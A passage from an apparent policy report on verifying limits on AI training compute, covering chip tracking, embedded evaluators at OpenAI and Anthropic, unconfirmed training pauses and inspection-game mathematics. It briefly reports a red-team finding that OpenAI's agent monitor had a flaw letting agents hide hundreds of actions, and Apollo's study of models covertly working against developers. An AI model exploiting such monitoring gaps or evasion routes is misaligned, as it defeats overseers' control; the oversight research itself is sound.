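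That limit rests on one piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The test also measured whether software could recognise a data centre in an image, which is easier than searching a country for one. Epoch, for example, looked for Amazon's sites in Mississippi after a newspaper had named the county. Epoch warns that its database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the classifier's limit.

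Satellites detect the heat a site gives off, which indicates how much power it uses. The compute a 10-megawatt site can hold depends on its chips' efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would power about 12,400 H100-equivalents, compared with about 4,800 with the older Huawei chips at Horinger. A country that can't obtain efficient chips therefore has more trouble hiding the same amount of computation.

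Utility records can reveal a building that looks ordinary from above but draws a large, steady load. They are weak evidence alone, because many factories also draw such loads, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state can refuse, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the records. Combining power records with satellite images still helps, because one method may detect a site that the other misses.

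Sales and customs records can reveal chips even when they don't identify the building that holds them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how an auditor could pick a random sample of chips and use invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records to follow them from the manufacturer to the final site. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because documents can be false and the trail often ends with one of many small resellers abroad. How well the method works depends more on how many times the chips were resold than on the size of the building.

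Whistleblowers and intelligence sources can reveal a site of any size, but a smaller site has fewer employees who might talk. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the suspected building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

Concealment makes all of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that a verifier could not confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this part of their analysis as highly uncertain.

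### When a violation needs less compute

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each problem, they ask what happens as a forbidden training run needs less compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because the verifier has to search for smaller sites among many more buildings, with fewer signs to go on. At a monitored site, inspectors already know about every chip, so lowering the limit does not by itself make the chips harder to watch, although more actors become able to break the rules and enforcement costs more. If monitoring fails, inspectors can have the power cut. New chips come from very few factories, and governments could halt production at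 any factory they can't monitor. Secret factories might become feasible if simpler chips were enough for a violation, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres using those chips.

The argument is convincing for an agreement that shuts data centres down, but less convincing for one that lets them keep running, because monitoring of known sites might fail sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that this monitoring works. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not model how two rival states would check each other's enforcement.

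How soon detection fails depends on the limit a treaty sets. Four of the eight proposals they compare set a limit on the compute used for a single training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is at the edge of what satellites reliably detect. At 40% utilisation, using the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, it would take these times to reach each limit:

| Limit on one run | Time for a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents |
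|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4 years |

Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce the highest limit for now, at least against operators who don't conceal their sites. They would not be enough to enforce the lowest limit, because a site too small for them to detect could exceed it within weeks.

The limits would probably have to fall as algorithms and data improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could after two years do work that requires 90,000 today. At the highest rate, it would match 600,000 after one year. This range is too wide to say with confidence how long a given detection limit will remain useful.

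### Tracking new chips and gathering existing ones

The first reason to think AI chips can be located is that few companies make and own them. Besides TSMC, production depends on the three makers of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on ASML, the sole supplier of the lithography machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If those companies and their governments cooperated, a verifier could account for most of the world's AI compute through declarations, without searching for it.

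*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft treaty that relies on this concentration. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate existing chips, move them into monitored sites and track new ones from production onwards. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster within the limit could not quickly complete a banned run.

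The threshold of 16 is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site satellites can reliably detect, so the treaty would have to rely on other evidence. Scher and colleagues list mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at a suspected site. They judge that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it, so they would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

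Tracking has to continue after a chip leaves the factory. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive. They give the same rating to a remote check in which a trusted server sends a chip a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The check provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and it cannot show where a chip went after it stops replying.

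Inspectors also need a list of what should be at each site. American export records show how many chips a customer has received, but not how many it still has. Even a correct list may not be enough. According to a 2026 indictment, three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and inspectors were shown non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

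Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If tracking of new chips succeeds, no more can reach hidden sites after the agreement begins, so the verifier needs to find hidden chips only once, at the start. This is the strongest reason to think the problem is manageable. It is also a reason to start tracking early. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so each year of delay adds many chips that someone would later have to find.

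Locating a high percentage of chips could be falsely reassuring. If a verifier accounted for 99.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 0.5% would be 100,000, enough for ten sites of about the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. A small hidden share may matter more where training needs little communication between sites, but how far this would hold for the most capable models is very uncertain.

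Some chips may also go uncounted because a government refuses to show them. Barnett points out that states may keep AI chips in military data centres and bar inspectors, and that some may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Even a state that had honestly counted every chip on its territory would then be unable to prove to a rival that its count was complete.

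## What outside evaluators can see inside AI companies

Counting chips does not show how their owners used them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let outside researchers work in their offices, mostly to look for misbehaving models and weak safeguards. These arrangements were not designed to verify a treaty, but they are the best available evidence of how much a leading AI company will show an outsider. One of them included figures on training compute.

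METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took part in most of them. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### From escorted visits to employee-level access

An early trial at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that both researchers had an escort on site and that the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

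METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the two groups had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the fixes.

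On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. UA.News gives no end date for the arrangement.

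METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the top tier to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's position is weaker than those inspectors', because it is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't remove its inspectors.

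How useful this access would be for verifying compute depends on what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see. If those teams can open the cluster logs, the records of which jobs received which chips, and the history of weight copies, METR's six researchers probably can too. But a team that studies dangerous behaviour may have little need for these records. The operator also keeps the records itself, so METR would still need an independent way to check that they were complete.

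### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the access: model checkpoints (saved snapshots of the weights), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with the staff responsible. OpenAI does not name cluster logs or records of weight copies, but it introduces the list with the word "including", so the list may not be complete. What each assessor receives depends on its task.

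| Assessor | What it will examine | Access or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints and training records; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitoring system | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run |
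| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient | A further study in 2027 of how test results affect release decisions |

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. They can examine relevant code and data, read the results of reinforcement learning runs and query intermediate versions of a model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

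Limiting the records to an agreed period probably does little harm to Apollo's work. If training has taught a model to deceive its developers, traces are likely to appear in many weeks of records. But a company that wanted to hide a training run or a transfer of weights could schedule it for weeks that the assessors had not asked for.

Apollo's publication rights are also conditional. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers would at least learn that a question had gone unanswered.

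### The dispute over employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (WXPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

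OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

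AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, CNA reported. Evaluators have been attacked as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He finds it telling that OpenAI linked them to the White House's AI accord without mentioning the pledge. The accord is a weaker standard, and he accepts that OpenAI may be meeting it.

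On the published terms, the critics are right about the pledge, because an employee doesn't need approval to talk to a colleague. OpenAI's better defence is that this is a first phase, and later agreements will show whether the company meant it. The restriction on conversations would also matter a great deal to a verifier, who is more likely to learn of an undeclared training run from an engineer than from documents the company has selected.

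### A study of the pace of development at Anthropic

METR's 5 November report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the best test so far of what an outsider can learn and pass on. The project began before the employee-level programme and is separate from it. METR examined company data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR unusually extensive data. METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, improvements in compute utilisation, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and measures of training compute in many areas of work. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few data requests, and METR called its pipeline of information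 "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about this estimate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

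That last finding is a rare case of an outsider making a claim about compute after seeing internal figures. But Anthropic's staff had collected those figures. If they had left out a cluster that began work this year, METR would have credited AI with progress that came from extra chips. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require a full inventory of the chips the company owns and rents, which was outside the question METR was there to answer.

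Readers can check much less than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

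Redaction need not be so heavy. Redactions removed little that mattered to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk of AI agents acting on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Redaction is a bigger problem for compute verification because training compute, like other sources of a company's progress, is closer to what Anthropic chose to withhold.

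Outsiders can look up the scores of released models, but those scores don't settle whether progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those. The public can read METR's conclusion about training compute but can't repeat the calculation.

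METR's access let it check some of Anthropic's public statements against internal ones. In August, Anthropic published a risk report and shared a fuller private version with METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

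METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has therefore published unwelcome findings despite depending on the company's goodwill. Satellites and power meters could not have revealed the difference between the two versions of the August report.

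### Whether anyone confirmed the pauses

OpenAI reported two pauses in training, one in August and a wider one in September. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. No outsider has publicly confirmed that any of this training stopped. METR's list of publications includes reviews of risk reports, attacks on monitoring systems and tests of new models from 2026, but no check of a pause.

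The two researchers from METR and Redwood finished at OpenAI on 11 August, a week before the company announced its first pause, but they were studying the monitoring of agents. METR was collecting data on Anthropic from 12 August. Its report gives rough dates for the training of three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as completed in July, August to September, and September to October. These dates are consistent with Anthropic's statement, because training could continue without the paused environments, but they are equally consistent with no pause at all.

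To confirm a pause like OpenAI's, an evaluator would have needed to do roughly the following:

1. On the first day, identify every run that the pause covers and record a hash of its latest snapshot, along with a list of the jobs that may continue.
2. Obtain a list of all clusters that could carry the paused runs, including rented ones, and compare it with the cloud providers' records.
3. Check for the whole two weeks that the permitted jobs account for the work the chips did, rerunning a random sample of them.
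4. At the restart, repeat the first stretch of training to confirm that it began from the recorded snapshot.

A small embedded team with access to the snapshots could carry out the first and last steps with few resources. These steps would show that the declared run resumed where it had stopped, but not that nobody had trained a copy in the meantime. To check for that, the evaluator also needs the two middle steps, which require full compute accounting and help from other companies.

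In August, METR did not yet have employee-level access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had not yet made its November agreements. An evaluator who arrives later can examine dated snapshots and logs, but these are weaker evidence if no outsider received their hashes at the time, because the company could have altered them. METR's new assessment at OpenAI might provide some of this evidence. It concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August. If they are the same run, its records should show when training started, but they would contain nothing about OpenAI's other chips.

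### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to declare training compute. Providers of general-purpose models must document the training time and the computing resources used, such as the number of operations, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. The Commission can demand further documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a provider for false information. But the duty to document does not put an independent inspector in the data centre to check the declared figure. The Act also only recommends that large developers hire outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

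NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation. But Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI auditors in 2026. Such laws will help verify compute if they give auditors the right to see allocation records and contracts for rented chips.

The White House's AI accord is voluntary and leaves signers much freedom over what their external auditors see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI cites its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can apparently make progress towards those commitments without opening its compute records.

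Without legal rights, evaluators have to accept the time and access they are offered. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

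The choice of evaluator is another weakness. In September, Anthropic announced its first embedded partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either firm's press release. METR has also disclosed ties, including close personal relationships between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. It is easier to regulate who pays the auditor, and field trials have tested the effect of doing so.

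### Agreed code on private data

METR's report contained redactions because people had to see the evidence to check it. A recent demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic suggests a way to avoid this for some questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how the participants could all inspect a program before it ran on private data from more than one organisation. Each side knew exactly what the program would calculate, and neither had to show its data to the other.

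Secrecy on both sides is useful because the evaluator may also have something to hide. A test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass. The method relies on hardware security features such as Confidential Computing, which recent Nvidia chips support. Harack thinks companies and AI security institutes could use the method at scale today for commercial models but, like Baker and colleagues, doubts current hardware would withstand a determined state.

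For METR's study, an agreed program could calculate the growth of training compute from Anthropic's records and release only the result. A second evaluator could then confirm the finding without learning the underlying figures. To check a pause, a program could search every cluster's job records for work that continued a paused run and report only whether it found any.

The answer would be only as reliable as the records, because the program could not detect a cluster that the operator had left out of them. For the longer term, Harack proposes hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, like the hashes in a training transcript, which would be checked later in a data centre that both sides oversee. This system could verify only the machines that produce the commitments. Finding other machines would still require chip counts, or an evaluator who can ask any engineer which clusters the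 company uses.

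## Calculating what an unobserved window allows

No published agreement with an outside evaluator provides for someone to watch a company's chips around the clock, and even a permanent sensor can fail. A verifier will therefore have to judge what an operator could have done during unobserved hours. For compute, the verifier can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the gap to get the most computation they could have done, because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

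### From unobserved hours to operations

Suppose all monitoring fails for 72 hours at a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 259,200 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

A long weekend would thus be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. That threshold still stood in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, although the Commission can change it as technology develops. Smaller clusters need longer:

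| Chips | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

An operator can trade chips for hours. Running 10,000 chips for 30 days uses the same 7.2 million chip-hours as running 100,000 for 72 hours. Short gaps also add up, because an operator can save a snapshot of the weights when observation resumes and continue from it in the next gap. If the largest cluster in the table went unobserved for one hour a day, the gaps would allow 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP over a year. The verifier therefore needs to keep a running total of unobserved chip-hours.

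The calculation also has to include compute used before the window, since the EU threshold applies to all the compute that went into a model. If a model had already used 9 × 10^24 FLOP when monitoring failed, the 100,000-chip cluster could take it past the threshold in seven hours.

The 40% figure describes ordinary training, and an operator might exceed it. Shavit cautiously assumes that a violator uses every chip at full speed. The cluster would then reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours and 2.6 × 10^25 in 72 hours. Less precise number formats would raise the maximum further, and the European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models.

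A ceiling is the most computation the chips could have done while unobserved. They may have been serving customers or standing idle, so a verifier should not treat a gap in monitoring, such as a broken camera, as a treaty violation in itself. The calculation is most useful for ruling things out. For example, even at full speed, 10,000 chips can't complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in one unobserved hour.

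The total for the hardware also differs from training compute as the law defines it. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers apply the formula above separately to each period with a constant number of chips, then add the results. They may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and recalculating intermediate results to save memory. But they must include compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A verifier who learns that a cluster ran only inference during a gap therefore can't assume that none of it counts as training compute.

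Developers can use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. At the threshold, 30% is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the example cluster could perform in about 21 hours. The margin allows for uncertainty in honest estimates, but it would also make computation done during an unobserved period shorter than that hard to notice in the declared total.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier who can't examine a whole site can check some of its racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. If v is the share of racks in violation and n is the number checked at random, then

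Chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − v)^n

If 50 of 1,000 racks are violating, v is 5%, and an inspector who checks 60 racks has a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, of finding at least one of them. The exact figure is nearly 96%, because the inspector would not check the same rack twice.

The chance of detection depends on the share of racks in violation. If the same 50 racks were among 10,000, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time. An operator with more equipment can therefore hide a violation of a given size more easily, unless the verifier increases the sample in proportion.

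The calculation so far assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If it does so with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − vd)^n. A test that recognises half of violations lowers the 95% to 78%, and the inspector would need 119 checks to get back to 95%. The formula also assumes that the test's failures are independent. If the operator has disguised all 50 racks in the same way and the test can't detect the disguise, checking more racks won't help. Disguised training runs caused a similar problem in the experiments on power data, where some remained hard to detect all day.

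As with power readings, false alarms add up. If each rack check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 60 checks at an honest site have a 45% chance of producing at least one, so the inspector needs a second, more thorough test for racks that fail the first.

The formula also assumes that the list of racks is complete. If the operator keeps 25 of the 50 violating racks off the list, the chance of finding one of the others falls to about 79%. If all 50 are missing, the chance is zero, even if the inspector checks every rack on the list. At the start of the field, the mathematician Melvin Dresher warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) that a party may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. For AI chips, the only protection is the independent evidence from sales, satellites and informants that goes into a chip count.

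### Random visits, fixed visits and continuous monitoring

A similar formula applies to time. If visits occur at random, with an average of T days between them, and a violation lasts t days, then

Chance that a visit falls during the violation = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where e is about 2.718. With one visit every 30 days on average, inspectors catch a three-day operation about 10% of the time, a 30-day operation 63% of the time and a 90-day operation 95% of the time. To catch the three-day operation with 95% probability, they would have to come about once a day.

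Random timing works because the operator can't use past visits to predict the next one. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a three-day operation that begins on the second is certain to finish before they return. Picking one random day in each month has a similar weakness, because after that visit the operator knows inspectors won't come again until the next month.

This reasoning changes if the violation leaves a trace that inspectors can find later. The table gives the chance of catching a three-day operation, assuming that inspectors always recognise a violation or its trace.

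| Observation | No lasting trace | Trace that lasts 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed visits every 30 days | 0% | 100%, at the next visit |
| Random visits, every 30 days on average | 10% | 88% |
| Continuous monitoring that never fails | 100% | 100% |

Fixed visits work better than random ones when a violation's trace lasts longer than the interval between visits, because inspectors are guaranteed to arrive before the trace disappears. Random visits can leave long gaps. If they average one every 30 days, there is a 5% chance that a given 90-day period has none. A regime could combine regular visits to look for lasting traces with surprise visits to catch violations that leave none.

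With continuous monitoring, the verifier doesn't face this choice until the equipment fails. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site inspections, which an operator can see and respond to, from remote surveillance, whose timing the operator may be unable to observe. Surveillance can therefore keep much of the benefit of surprise even when the verifier can't review everything. If cameras record all the time and analysts review a random tenth of the footage, the operator can't tell which hours will go unreviewed.

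### How many chips an inspector would have to sample

Shavit's design creates a deliberate lasting trace by having chips store hashes at random moments. Assuming that each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The estimates assume chips as fast as Nvidia's H100.

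| Limit on one run | Operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of samples rises in proportion to the operator's stock, as it did with the racks. It falls as the limit rises, because a larger run must involve more chips. The estimates apply to runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. To catch runs nearer the limit, a verifier can set the target at half the limit, which requires more samples.

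An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that this raises the chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%, because inspectors then have more opportunities to examine each chip.

The same stored hashes could help an inspector check what the chips did during the 72-hour window. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 26% chance of taking at least one in three days. If all 100,000 chips took part in an undeclared run, an inspector who later examined eight of them at random would have a 91% chance of finding a snapshot from it. If only 5% of the chips took part, the inspector would need to examine about 177 for a 90% chance. These figures assume that the chips keep recording during the gap. If the fault or tampering that stopped the monitoring also disabled the snapshots, the inspector could still look for physical damage to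 the chips, but would have no record of what they had trained.

### Inspection games

The formulas for visits treat the operator's timing as given. A real operator chooses when to cheat, and may know how many inspections the verifier has left. Game theorists call such contests "inspection games". Dresher's 1962 paper, written for the American research institute RAND, considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events. One of its examples was inspecting a limited number of seismic events under a nuclear test ban, the issue on which the 1963 talks stalled. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes its later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

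In one of Dresher's games, an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The operator sees each inspection, so it knows how many remain, and it can commit one violation. The inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the same period. An operator who knew when an inspection was coming would avoid it, and an inspector who knew when the violation was coming would inspect then. Both therefore do best to choose at random, with probabilities that change as inspections run out.

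A general solution appears in work by von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. If a successful violation is worth 1 to the operator and being caught costs b, the operator's expected gain under best play is

C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With one inspection in 12 months and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), this comes to 11/13, so the operator can expect 85% of the value of an undetected violation. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first month with probability 1/13, in the second, if the inspection is still unused, with probability 1/12, and so on.

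A larger penalty can replace extra visits. Raising the penalty to ten times the gain cuts the operator's expectation from 85% to 50%, while adding two inspections at the lower penalty cuts it to 55%. Three inspections with the higher penalty cut it to about 5%.

The operator can still expect 50% with one inspection and a severe penalty because it can wait until the inspector has come and then break the rules safely for the rest of the year. Von Stengel also analyses a version in which the inspector commits in advance to the same random schedule. The operator then obeys the rules only while inspections remain. A treaty with an annual quota is therefore weakest after the last visit of the year. The parties could avoid this by setting an average rate of visits instead of a quota, or by keeping the number of remaining visits secret.

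Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best schedule depends on the penalty and on the periods and inspections remaining, but not on whether an earlier violation went undetected. A verifier can therefore plan its next visits without first deciding what happened during a gap.

### When a penalty is large enough

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simpler condition for deterrence. An operator who weighs only gains and penalties will obey if

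Chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Combining this with the formula for random visits shows how often inspectors would have to come. The last column uses 80 seconds, the time a fast link needs to send one terabyte of weights.

| Penalty compared with gain | Chance of detection needed | Average time between visits: three-day operation | Average time between visits: 80-second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
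| Ten times as large | 9% | 31 days | 14 minutes |
| Equal | 50% | 4 days | 2 minutes |
| One tenth as large | 91% | 30 hours | 33 seconds |

Monthly visits could deter a three-day training run if the penalty is severe. No realistic schedule of visits would deter someone from copying weights, so stopping that requires continuous monitoring or a physical barrier. But a state might expect an advanced model to bring a military advantage that outweighs any penalty a treaty could impose. The chance of detection needed to deter a training run would then also approach 100%.

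Avenhaus tests a related model on ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. In theory, inspectors should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the fines should then cover the cost of the checks. Munich's actual rate was close to this, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and the inspectors took too little account of when and how often different people travelled. A data-centre operator that learned of an inspection from a visa application would have the same advantage.

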